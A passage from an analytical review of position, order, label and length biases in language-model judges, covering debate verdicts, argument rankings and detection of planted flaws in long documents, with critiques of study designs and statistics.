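Sanayei and colleagues produced the new orders by topological sorting, which arranges linked items so that all the links point the same way. They also do not state whether this put every reply after the claim it answers or before it. If replies came first, each debate would run backwards and end with its title claim. The chain-of-thought prompts would also be misleading, because they ask how each argument supports or attacks "arguments appearing before it".

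If each reply had to come after the claim it answers, the sobriety debate could be ordered in 630 ways, all starting with the title claim. The experiment would still not separate the effect of being first from the effect of being the title claim.

The results also do not show which positions the model favoured. An average rho can fall because the model prefers certain positions or because the new order makes the replies harder to follow. Each argument appeared in up to five new positions. The model's rankings could help to separate these explanations by showing whether arguments rose or fell as they moved, but Sanayei and colleagues report only the averages.

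### Equal-sized groups and fixed widths

Quartiles divide data into groups of about equal size, but their boundaries depend on the data. "The longest quarter" can mean arguments of more than 100 words in one debate and more than 40 in another. Bennette and Vickers describe two studies that reached different conclusions about whether hospitals that perform more colon cancer operations have fewer deaths. The lowest quartile was hospitals with up to 57 cases in six years in one study and fewer than 61 cases in three years in the other, so the annual cutoff was about twice as high in the second study.

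Fixed-width groups avoid this problem. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them in PosIR, a test of systems that find the right document for a search query. Position effects are hard to measure in these systems, as they are in LLM judges. Only a long document can have its relevant passage 1,500 tokens from the start, so if a system misses that passage, the cause could be the passage's position or the document's length.

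Zeng and colleagues sorted the queries into four groups by the length of the correct document, in steps of 512 tokens up to 2,048. Within each group, they divided each document into 20 equal parts and recorded which part contained the relevant passage. They call the groups Q1 to Q4, but these aren't quartiles because they don't contain equal numbers of queries.

They then measured unevenness within each length group as the percentage by which the lowest score across the 20 stretches fell below the highest. The average for ten systems rose from 18% for the shortest documents to 41% for the longest. A design that ignored document length could not have shown that position mattered more in longer documents.

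This approach needs a lot of data. PosIR has about 42,000 queries per language, or around 500 for each combination of length group and stretch. More groups also make large gaps more likely by chance. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of 20 equally noisy scores is 3.735 standard errors, compared with 2.059 for four, according to Minitab's table.

Fixed widths would work badly for a single debate. With steps of 40 words, the sobriety debate's eight arguments would fall into groups of three, three, one and one, and a rank correlation can't be calculated for one argument. Across many debates, fixed widths would be practical for length. For position, the choice between fixed widths and quartiles depends on whether the study is about distance from the start or the share of the debate already read. The eighth argument comes last in the sobriety debate but only about a third of the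 way through a debate with 25 arguments.

### A better test

The simplest improvement is to calculate a signed rank error for every argument, which is its reference rank minus the rank the judge gave it. A positive number means that the judge placed the argument too high. These are the average errors for the two invented judges of the sobriety debate, with tied arguments sharing a reference rank:

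| Arguments | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +3.25 | −2.75 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.25 | −3.25 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | +2 |
| 7 and 8 | −2 | +4 |

The judges had identical quartile scores, but their signed errors show they favour opposite ends of the debate. When debates differ in size, each error should be divided by the number of arguments minus one, so that moving from last place to first always counts as 1.

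Signed errors have a weakness of their own. A judge that guesses will tend to place strong arguments too low and weak ones too high, because its rankings drift towards the middle. If early arguments are weaker on average according to the reference, the judge will seem to favour them. Regression, which estimates the effect of several properties at once, can allow for this:

judge's rank = a + b × reference rank + c × position + d × length + e × role

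Here, role is 1 for a title claim and 0 for any other argument. The coefficient c estimates position preference and d length preference, each with the other properties held constant. Adding a term for reference rank × position would test whether accuracy depends on position, because it lets the judge's agreement with the reference vary by position. Bennette and Vickers recommend flexible curves instead of quartiles when an effect may not follow a straight line, though they still use quartiles for a first look at the data.

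Researchers already use models of this kind for other judging tasks. *OSCAR* (2026) combines terms for position, length and whether the judge and the text come from the same model family. *Skewed Score* (2025) provides a general framework for estimating several biases together, with the uncertainty in each.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that regression can't separate length from quality if nothing else is known about quality. Suppose a judge gives a 100-word argument a score of 5. The argument may deserve a 5, or it may deserve a 4 and have gained a point for length. If the argument only ever appears at one length, both explanations fit equally well. The debate study has a reference ranking to help with this, but QuAD ignores the arguments' content. If longer arguments contain better evidence, the regression would count deserved credit as length preference.

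The margins of error should come from resampling whole debates, because arguments in the same debate are not independent. A researcher would draw 19 debates at random (allowing repeats), recalculate every result, and do this thousands of times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, resamples whole groups this way.

Ignoring which items come from the same text can make results look far too precise. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was 1.34 points when he accounted for questions sharing a passage and 0.44 when he did not. Sanayei and colleagues count nearly 50,000 pairwise checks per model, but all come from 19 debates and three acts of a play.

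The spread needs a separate check because it is almost always above zero, even for an unbiased judge. One could repeatedly assign the arguments in each debate to quartiles at random, recalculate the spread each time, and count how often it reaches the observed value. This would need no new rankings from the models. Reducing the spread expected by chance for a single ranking to about 0.10 would take roughly 120 debates with pooling, or 200 with averaging.

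With enough data, differences between groups become clear. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and measured how much the judges preferred the first answer. The average was +0.21 for English (95% interval 0.20 to 0.23) and +0.11 for Urdu (0.10 to 0.13). These intervals are far enough apart that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The most direct test is to move an item and change nothing else, which works best when the order is arbitrary. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) shuffled lists of products or other items that a model had to rank as recommendations. They checked whether the model's preference within each pair and its final list stayed the same. The consistency measures mostly agreed with each other, but they could differ from the average advantage of each position.

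Some arguments in a debate can be moved without disrupting the conversation. In the sobriety debate, argument 2 replies only to the title claim, and nobody replies to it. It could be placed second, fourth, sixth or eighth without separating any other claim from its reply, and its reference score would be 0.5 in each position. If a judge consistently ranked it higher in one of those positions, neither its content nor its length could be the reason.

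## Do model judges favour the side that speaks last in a debate?

In tests published in 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to name the side that spoke last as the winner of a debate. Most newer judges have no clear lean, though some favour the side that argues first and others the side that argues second. The quartile results of Sanayei and colleagues can't settle the question, because ranking the arguments within a debate is a different task from picking a winner.

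A judge that seems to favour the last speaker may instead be reacting to the speaker's label or to the order of the options in the final question. Suppose Pro opens a debate and Con closes it, the prompt labels them A and B, and the final question is whether A or B won. Con spoke last, but Con also has the label B and is named last in the question. A judge that prefers the letter B will pick Con more often, and so will a judge that prefers whichever option it read most recently. Only an experiment that changes one of these features at a time can separate their effects.

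### Online debates

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) ran such experiments on debates from debate.org. There, one user argued for a motion (Pro) and another against it (Con) in written rounds, and readers voted on who had made the more convincing arguments. The researchers used debates of three to five rounds in which the winner led by more than two votes.

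Con spoke last in about 78% of these debates and won more of them than Pro did. A judge that favoured Con would therefore appear to favour the last speaker. To prevent this, Liu, Liu and He drew a balanced sample of 1,300 debates. Each side spoke last in half of them, and won half the debates in which it spoke last and half of those in which it spoke first. A perfect judge would pick Pro and Con equally often, whoever spoke last.

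With Pro labelled A and Con labelled B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 64% of debates, although last speakers had won only half of them. It picked Pro 389 times and Con 253 times when Pro spoke last, and Pro 215 times and Con 427 times when Con spoke last. It was therefore right about 27 percentage points more often when the last speaker was the real winner than when the other side was. GPT-4 picked the last speaker in 55% of debates, which corresponds to a gap of 10 points.

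The question named Pro first in all of these debates, so the order of the names can't explain the difference. That order also affected the verdicts, which the researchers measured by rerunning the debates with the names in random order. Compared with that random order, always naming Con second moved 86 of GPT-3.5's verdicts from Pro to Con and 25 from Con to Pro. For GPT-4, it moved 54 to Con and 6 to Pro.

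The effect of the labels ranged from slight to very large. When −1 stood for Pro instead of Con, 556 of GPT-3.5's verdicts changed from Con to Pro and only 33 changed the other way. With the usual labels (1 for Pro, −1 for Con), it picked Con 409 times and Pro 238 times even in debates that Pro had closed, so the labels affected its verdicts more than speaking last did. The letters M and N, which are adjacent in the alphabet but don't suggest a ranking, produced little bias.

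To put these counts on a common scale, the table shows how many percentage points more often each model picked a side after each change. The figures for naming are doubled because a random order changes only about half of the debates.

| Change | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking last instead of first | 27 | 10 |
| Being named second instead of first | about 9 | about 7 |
| Having the label B instead of A | about 9 | about 2 |
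| Having the label −1 instead of 1 | about 40 | about 12 |

The effects of naming and labels are clearly errors, because the model read the same debates each time and only the surrounding wording changed. The first row compares different debates, some closed by Pro and others by Con, so it is weaker evidence of error.

Liu, Liu and He also tested GPT-4 on debates from the IQ2 collection, which average about 17,600 words, compared with 1,575 for the online debates. Their balanced sample had only 52 debates. GPT-4 picked Pro in 11 of the 26 debates that Pro closed and 7 of the 26 that Con closed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The order in which the question named the two sides had a far larger effect. With the labels A and B, GPT-4 picked Con in 94% of the debates when the question named Con second and 35% when it named Con first.

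### Championship debates

The most lopsided result comes from *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024). The researchers transcribed 22 debates, averaging about 15,000 tokens each, from the knockout rounds of university debating championships. Each debate has four teams of two speakers, with two teams for the motion (the government) and two against it (the opposition). The opening government and opening opposition teams alternate for the first four speeches, the closing teams alternate for the other four, and closing opposition speaks last. Each team competes with all three others, including the one on its own side. The human judges chose two winners in 16 debates and one in the other six. Where there were two winners, the researchers accepted either as a correct answer.

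Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 read each debate in full and name the best team. They ran GPT-4 and Debatrix, their own judging system, three times each on every debate.

| Verdicts out of 66 | Opening government | Opening opposition | Closing government | Closing opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 56 |
| Debatrix | 13 | 21 | 15 | 17 |
| Expected from the real results | 12 | 30 | 13.5 | 10.5 |

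GPT-4 picked the final team 56 times, more than five times the expected number, and never picked either opening team. Its verdicts were correct 34.8% of the time, whereas choosing a team at random would have been correct about 43% of the time, because most of the debates had two winners.

This experiment doesn't separate the effect of speaking last from that of being named last, because the teams always had the same names and the prompt described them in speaking order, with closing opposition last. The three runs of each debate used a temperature of 0, so the 66 verdicts carry little more information than 22 would. Even so, a result this extreme is very unlikely to be due to chance.

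Debatrix reads a debate one speech at a time. For each speech, the model receives the text and its own analyses of the earlier speeches, then writes an analysis of how the speech argues its case and answers the others. After the last speech, the model combines the analyses into an assessment of the whole debate and uses that to pick a winner. It does this separately for argument, evidence, language and clash (how well the teams engage with each other), then merges the four assessments.

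The model therefore bases its final verdict on eight analyses, and the full text of the last speech no longer comes just before the question. However, the last speaker may still have some advantage, because the model analyses the first speech before it has seen any replies, while its analysis of the last speech can include everything that speech refuted.

Debatrix spread its verdicts much more evenly across the teams, although it still picked closing opposition more often than expected. Its accuracy was 51.5%, and most of the improvement over GPT-4 comes from this more even spread. If each system had kept its number of picks for each team but assigned them to debates at random, GPT-4 would have scored about 29% and Debatrix about 46%. Both beat these scores by roughly six points, so Debatrix was hardly better than GPT-4 at telling which debates a given team had won. Always picking opening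 opposition, which won 16 of the 22 debates, would have scored 73%.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. Debatrix ran on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and Liang and colleagues didn't test it on GPT-4. ChatGPT couldn't serve as a baseline because most of the debates were too long for it to read at once. A version of Debatrix that read speech by speech but considered all the criteria together scored only 30.3%, so reading in stages was not enough by itself.

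Debatrix takes in more tokens than a judge that reads the debate once. If each of the eight speeches has x tokens, a single reading takes in 8x. Debatrix also rereads its analysis of each speech with every later speech and again at the end, which adds 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 analyses. An analysis is about a sixth as long as a speech, so these add 6x, for a total of 14x, or 1.75 times as much input. Handling the four criteria separately raises this to about seven times. At the time, GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token as ChatGPT, so running Debatrix on ChatGPT was still cheaper than having GPT-4 read the debate once.

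### Does the last speaker deserve the credit?

Liang and colleagues suggest that when the teams are equally strong, a model may prefer the team that speaks last because it can refute the others, who get no chance to reply. That preference could be deserved credit for unanswered arguments instead of bias.

The human judges in the championship debates heard the same unanswered speeches, but they chose closing opposition as the winner in only 6 of the 22. The rules also limit the advantage of speaking last, since the closing teams may not add new arguments in their final speeches. In this small sample, GPT-4 therefore favoured the last team far more than the human judges did.

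A similar argument applies to the balanced online debates, where last speakers won exactly half by reader vote but received 64% of GPT-3.5's verdicts. The voters could see who spoke last, so their votes should already include any credit for having the last word.

This answers the objection only in part. Readers' votes are an imperfect measure of who argued better, and if readers give the last word too little credit, a model that gives it more could be right. Balancing the sample can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Last speakers won 67.5% of the debates in the original collection. If they won so often because they usually had the stronger case, their wins may have been clearer than their losses. Suppose a judge with no preference is right in 85% of the debates that last speakers won and 75% of those they lost, because the wins are easier to recognise. In a balanced sample, it would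 pick the last speaker in (85 + 25)/2 = 55% of debates, the same as GPT-4. Explaining GPT-3.5's 64% this way would require a 27-point gap in accuracy, which seems too large.

The 67.5% figure also makes the original debates a poor test, because a judge that favours the last speaker will often pick the right side by accident.

Researchers could test the objection directly by giving a model each debate with and without its final speech, or with one more reply from the other side. If the last speaker's advantage comes from being unanswered, a good reply should remove it. If the advantage passes to whichever side now speaks last, even with a weak speech, the model is reacting to position.

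Liang and colleagues come close to such a test with 25 debates from a Catalan tournament, where the side that opens also closes. GPT-4 did better than Debatrix on these debates, and they suggest that the change in speaking order may have reduced GPT-4's bias. However, one side still speaks last, so a preference for the last speaker should have remained. They don't report how often GPT-4 picked the side that closed.

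### Human judges

Speaking order can influence people too, and in one recent experiment they favoured the side that spoke first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters took turns to set the scene, argue and rebut, so the side that opened each stage never had the last word.

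Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The gap was wider (75% and 32%) in debates that the researchers had not altered for their main experiment, although only 72 people judged those. Overall, participants sided with the first speaker about 61% of the time, while GPT-3.5 sided with the last speaker 64% of the time.

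Speaking order may not be the cause, because the experiment used only four stories and each had a fixed order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% in one story to 72% in another. If the two stories in which that side spoke first happened to be easier, the results would show the same pattern. Running each story in both orders would have ruled this out.

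In the debate.org votes, by contrast, last speakers won about two-thirds of the debates. That doesn't prove that readers favour the last word either, because the second speaker on such websites has often chosen to accept a challenge, and people may choose challenges they expect to win. Neither set of results supports treating human judges as free of order effects.

### Debates between AI systems

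When the debaters are AI systems, researchers can design the debate so that neither side has the last word. Khan and colleagues had both sides argue simultaneously in each round, so neither could answer the other's final argument, and a fair judge had no reason to care which side appeared first in the transcript.

Model judges' accuracy could change a great deal when the two sides swapped places, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive as the human judges, who showed little position bias in these debates. Still, in about a quarter of cases, GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict after the swap despite being more than 98% confident. The swap also switched the answers' A and B labels, so the effect could come from the labels, the order or both.

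Judging each debate in both orders and averaging the results stops either side from gaining an advantage from speaking order, but it doesn't make the judge more reliable. A judge that always picks the side that speaks first will be right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy averages 50%.

Khan and colleagues also had to control the length of the arguments. They ran a tournament between debaters that aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo gave better ratings to debaters with higher targets. For the main experiments, they asked for about 100 words and rejected any argument under 70 or over 150. This keeps the two sides roughly equal in length, although one argument can still be twice as long as the other.

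Speaking order had a small effect on verdicts in *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), which used GPT-4o to debate whether news items were real or fake. One GPT-4o judge summarised each debate, and five others divided points between the sides for qualities such as factual accuracy and reasoning. Reversing the speaking order changed 12 of 200 verdicts, and replacing the labels "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed 9.

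Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with order or labels, because the debaters wrote their speeches at a temperature of 0.7 and a second run could produce different arguments even with the same settings. Han and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when the debates are rerun with the same settings. They also don't state which side gained from the changed verdicts, so the 12 changes limit how much the order could have mattered but don't show a preference for the first or last speaker. GPT-4o may also have been able to identify some of the news items as false without the debate, which would make its verdicts harder to shift.

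### Newer judges

The broadest recent test uses legal disputes, which often have no answer that a model could already know. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. GPT-4o wrote one argument for one party, and GPT-5.1 wrote one for the other. Neither replied to the other, so the side presented second did not get an unanswered rebuttal.

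They then presented each pair of arguments to 20 judges in both orders. Some judges were the same model at different reasoning settings. The table shows some of the judges, at the higher setting unless marked otherwise.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Verdicts for the party shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 44% |
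| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22% | 41% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 24% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% |

Suttle and Lillis write that eight judges had a statistically significant preference, three for the first party and five for the second. They count Gemini among the three, but their results table gives it an almost even split, with a p-value of 0.74. Without Gemini, two judges favoured the first party and five the second. About one of 20 unbiased judges would cross the significance threshold by chance. Even closely related models could differ. With reasoning turned on, the smaller Qwen3 model favoured the first party and the larger one favoured the second.

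Changed verdicts were far more common than consistent preferences. GPT-5 nano changed 58% of its verdicts, about as many as would change if it had tossed a coin, but split them almost evenly between the first and second speakers.

Some of the changes in verdict when the order changes are ordinary randomness. To check how much, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the cases without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. Gemini did so 92% of the time. They compare the remaining 8% with the 11% of its verdicts that changed with the order, but two runs can disagree more often than either one departs from the usual answer. If each run gives the usual answer 92% of the time, two runs will differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of cases, so Gemini's 11% could be entirely random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for at most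 6% disagreement, so randomness of this size can't account for its 18%. Judges might be less consistent when they read arguments on both sides, and only repeating the full prompt in the same order would show how much.

Reversing the order also changed which party the prompt named first, so this study also cannot separate the effect of speaking order from that of naming order. The labels are less of a concern because the judges answered with the parties' real names.

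The direction of the preference seems to depend on the judge and the task. In *PRIMEAPE*, twelve models compared pairs of responses in both orders. They picked whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second party in the legal cases and the second summary in *BayesJudge*.

Order also matters when models take part in a debate instead of judging it. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed a problem in turn and settled it by majority vote. The strongest model influenced the answer more when it spoke first than when it spoke last, perhaps because the others had already committed themselves to an answer by the time it spoke last. The group was also more accurate when the strongest model spoke first.

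## Do judges overlook flaws in the middle of a long document?

Some judges miss more flaws in the middle of a long document than near either end, but others miss the most at the beginning or the end. Judges also tend to miss more flaws in longer documents, partly because they list fewer when one reply has to cover the whole document.

### Finding answers in a long input

The idea that models use the middle of a long input poorly comes from research on question answering. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages, and varied the position of the one passage that contained the answer. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered correctly 75.8% of the time when that passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages at all, it scored 56.1%, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth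 passage.

Not every model did so poorly in the middle. Claude-1.3's accuracy only ranged from 55.9% to 60.1% across the positions, and the smallest Llama 2 models did best when the information was at the end and gained little when it was at the beginning.

A test by Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Ada-LEval*, is closer to judging. They took questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and told models to pick the most helpful answer from a list. The correct choice was the one that the person asking had accepted. To make the input longer, the researchers added answers to similar questions. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores, in per cent:

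| Place of the accepted answer | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76.5 | 82.5 | 86.5 | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| Middle | 74.5 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Last | 57.5 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 26.5 |

At 16,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo did worst when the accepted answer came last. Its score was 36 percentage points lower than at 1,000 tokens when the answer was in the middle and 31 points lower when it was at the end, but no lower when it was at the beginning. Claude-2, by contrast, did best when the accepted answer came last at four of the five lengths.

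High scores for the first position may partly reflect a preference for whichever answer comes first. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, scored 29%, 33% and 34% in the three positions at 1,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, with about 100 wrong answers per question, it scored 25%, 0% and 1%. A model that often picked the first answer without comparing it with the others would score similarly.

### Planted flaws

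When a judge misses a flaw, it always rates the passage too high, whereas a mistake in picking a winner can favour either candidate. A judge that misses flaws mainly in the middle of a document is therefore lenient towards the middle, unless it also raises more false alarms there.

The most controlled test of this kind is in *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 2.5 wrote eight responses to each of 100 instructions, ranging from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then made two versions of each response, one containing a false statement or harmful phrase and the other containing a similar but true or harmless one in the same place. The judge should prefer the second version.

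Both versions have a matching insertion in the same place, so the judge can't find the flawed one just by noticing a sentence that interrupts the text or by generally preferring early or late passages.

Huang and colleagues made one insertion for every 1,000 tokens, spread evenly through the response, and produced 7,200 pairs. That total fits one pair per insertion, because the eight lengths give 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 pairs for each of 100 instructions and two kinds of flaw. If so, each flawed response contained only one flaw, and an 8,000-token response surrounded it with about eight times as much text as the shortest response did.

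They tested two judges. GPT-4o is a generative judge, which writes its verdict as text. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B is a sequence classifier, a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number for each text. On the main part of the benchmark, where the judge usually picks the best of four responses, GPT-4o scored 60.9% and the much smaller classifier scored 68.2%.

GPT-4o judged responses with planted flaws most accurately when they were 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, and its accuracy generally fell as they got longer. It was less accurate when the flaw was in the middle than near the beginning or the end. The classifier's accuracy was less affected by length, but was higher when the flaw was near the end.

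Huang and colleagues connect GPT-4o's results with the finding that language models answer questions less accurately when the relevant information is in the middle of the input. They suggest that the classifier learns to concentrate on the later part of its input because of how it is trained. Classifiers learn from pairs of texts that begin with the same instruction and differ only in the response that follows, so the first part never helps to tell the two apart.

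This explains why a classifier might ignore the instruction, but not why it would neglect the start of a response, since two training responses can differ from their first sentence. The explanation is more plausible if the training responses were short. If the instruction and response are each 300 tokens long, every difference between the two responses is in the second half of the input. A classifier that learned to focus on the second half, instead of on whatever follows the instruction, would neglect the first few thousand tokens of a long response. Researchers could test this by training one classifier on pairs with very short instructions and another on pairs with long ones.

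Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 new training pairs into four groups by response length and trained both types of judge on each group. The classifiers scored about the same whichever group they were trained on, while the generative judges tended to score higher after training on longer responses. But these scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show whether the classifiers' preference for the end changed.

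The comparison between types also uses only one model of each type. GPT-4o and the Skywork model differ in size, maker and training data, and any of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

### Errors in financial documents

Most models also did worst on the middle in a test on real documents, although the gap was less clear. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), He, Gu and colleagues collected 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and had GPT-4o insert errors into them. Five finance experts checked the errors and removed unsuitable ones, leaving about four per document.

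Some of the errors, such as the date 30 February, violate general knowledge. Others are misused financial terms or contradictions within the document. In one report, passenger numbers grew by 10.9% according to the text but by 5.7% according to the table below it. A judge gets credit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the right type of error.

He et al. divided each document into three parts and scored nine models on the errors in each part. "Reasoning off" means the model answered without first writing out its reasoning.

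| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.67 | 13.07 | 20.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 9.32 | 12.01 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.04 | 9.19 | 16.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 7.76 | 6.01 | 9.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.52 | 4.95 | 7.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.70 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.55 | 11.06 | 3.56 |
| Fin-R1 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.48 | 2.12 | 5.45 |

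He et al. conclude that errors are easiest to detect at the end and hardest in the middle. The advantage at the end is the clearer result, with seven of the nine models doing best there. Average scores were 7.1 for the beginning, 6.5 for the middle and 10.4 for the end. Six models did worst in the middle, but GPT-3.5-turbo did best there, and Qwen3-14B with reasoning off did worst at the beginning.

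The paper doesn't name the measure behind these scores. It can't be the share of all planted errors that a model found, because Qwen3-14B found 37.5% overall, which is higher than its score for any of the three parts. Comparing one model's scores across the parts is therefore safer than relying on their absolute values.

The three parts may also have contained different kinds of error. Qwen3-14B's F1, a score that both false alarms and missed errors lower, was 71% for impossible dates and 2% for ambiguous wording. That gap is far larger than any between positions, so even a slightly harder mix of errors in the middle could make the model look worse at judging that part.

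Some errors don't have a single position. To make the test harder, the researchers joined paragraphs from distant parts of a document, such as the first and the last, then planted contradictions between them. A judge has to compare both paragraphs to notice such an error.

### Other weak places

Language models that judge computer code can be worst at finding flaws near the end of a file. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) asked models including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to find security flaws in whole files. They started with more than 750 real flaws, but these were unevenly distributed across file sizes and positions, so in a second experiment they moved the same faulty lines to different places in files of different sizes.

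The models tended to miss all three types of flaw when they appeared towards the end of the larger files, a pattern Sovrano and colleagues call "lost in the end". Their models included GPT-4o, the judge that was weakest in the middle of the responses in Long-form RewardBench, although the two studies may have used different versions.

Models can also perform worst at the beginning of a document. In *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026), models had to identify which small units of a document were important. The researchers had expected the most errors in the middle but found them concentrated in the first third, especially for Claude and Qwen. Most of the errors at the beginning were important units the models missed, while later in the documents they marked too many units as important. However, many documents put their main points first, which gives models more important units to miss there.

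Even when models only have to retrieve a fact, they do not always do worst when it is in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) hid facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the beginning. Any explanation based on how models distribute attention across a text has to account for all these patterns.

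### Position and surrounding text

A flaw's position and the length of the text are hard to separate because a flaw can't move without changing what surrounds it. If b tokens come before a flaw of f tokens and a tokens come after it, the whole text has

L = b + f + a

tokens. Moving the flaw towards the end of a text of fixed length increases b and reduces a by the same amount. Adding an introduction increases b and L together. No experiment can change just one of b, a and L.

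"The middle" is ambiguous because a flaw's relative position depends on the document's length. A flaw halfway through a 1,000-token text has about 500 tokens before it. Adding 7,000 tokens after the flaw puts it near the beginning of the document, though it is still the same distance from the first word. If the judge then finds it less often, the cause could be the total length or the greater distance from the end. Adding the 7,000 tokens before the flaw instead would help separate the two, because the total length would be the same but the flaw would be as close to the end as it was in the short text.

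The studies of planted flaws and of computer code both varied position and length, and in both, the effect of position depended on length. GPT-4o did well on short responses, and the code models' weakness at the end of files appeared in larger ones. Sovrano and colleagues also cut files into smaller pieces. With the best piece size for each model, recall (the share of flaws found) rose by more than 37% on average.

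The effect of length seems even stronger in the financial documents. The best F1 by any model was about 60% on industry research reports, which were among the shortest documents, and under 10% on bond prospectuses, which were among the longest. But prospectuses differ from research reports in more than length, and F1 tends to fall in long documents even if a judge finds flaws just as often.

Suppose, for example, that a judge always finds two of the four errors in a document and raises one false alarm for every 4,500 words. F1 is twice the number of correct reports, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed errors. For a 4,500-word document, F1 is 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or 57%. In a 72,000-word document with four errors, the judge raises 16 false alarms, and F1 drops to 4/(4 + 16 + 2), or 18%. This longer document resembles those in a special set used in the study,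 which averaged about 71,500 words but had only 3.5 errors each.

Cutting a document into pieces can also cause false alarms. He and colleagues compared the two approaches with prompts that included examples and asked for all types of error at once. Averaged over five model settings, recall of the planted errors rose from 28% with whole documents to 38% with pieces, but the share of reports that were correct fell from 37% to 15%, so the whole-document approach had the better F1. Splitting a document also hides contradictions between distant paragraphs.

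### How much the judge has to report

A judge may read a flaw but not report it. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, studied this by having Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o check machine translations for errors. The models received the same translations as segments of one or a few sentences, as whole documents, and as random groups of five documents. Including the original text, these inputs averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, respectively.

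The models listed significantly fewer translation errors when they evaluated a whole document at once than when they evaluated it in smaller pieces, although an ideal judge would list the same errors either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens per whole document, while its lists for the separate segments of the same document added up to about 1,000 tokens.

Some of the extra errors reported in the segments could be false alarms, so a longer list is not necessarily better. But as the inputs grew, Haiku and GPT-4o also ranked translation systems less accurately, measured against a ranking based on human annotations.

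Domhan and Zhu suggest that models are not used to writing such long replies. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens, and Claude would have needed about twice that many to list every error it found in the segments.

Tests on scientific papers also suggest that the length of a model's list affects its score. *FLAWS* (2025) planted one error in each of 713 versions of machine-learning papers and let models list up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8%. When only the first three passages count, the scores are much closer, at 19.2% and 15.7%. GPT-5 typically listed nine passages and Gemini only four, so much of the difference came from the length of their lists.

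These scores are low partly by design, because the researchers had a model plant the errors and discarded those it could find again. The results also aren't broken down by position, so they don't show whether the models missed more errors in the middle.

### Checking one sentence at a time

Domhan and Zhu call their remedy Focus Sentence Prompting. The prompt includes the full original and the full translation, repeats one sentence of the translation separately, and tells the judge to list the errors in only that sentence. The researchers run the prompt once for each sentence and combine the lists. The judge must find the matching part of the original on its own, so nobody needs to pair the sentences beforehand.

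With this method, the number of errors the models listed became much more stable across the three sizes, particularly for GPT-4o. Ranking accuracy largely stopped falling with length, and in long inputs the passages the models marked overlapped more with those human annotators marked. Giving the models five examples about as long as the test text helped much less. It only slightly increased the number of errors listed, and accuracy still fell for longer texts.

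The method worked even though the judge still had the whole document, which suggests that the amount of text around an error was not the main problem. The method gave the judge a smaller task with less need to search. It also repeated each sentence after the full document, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from shorter replies and how much from the sentence's new position.

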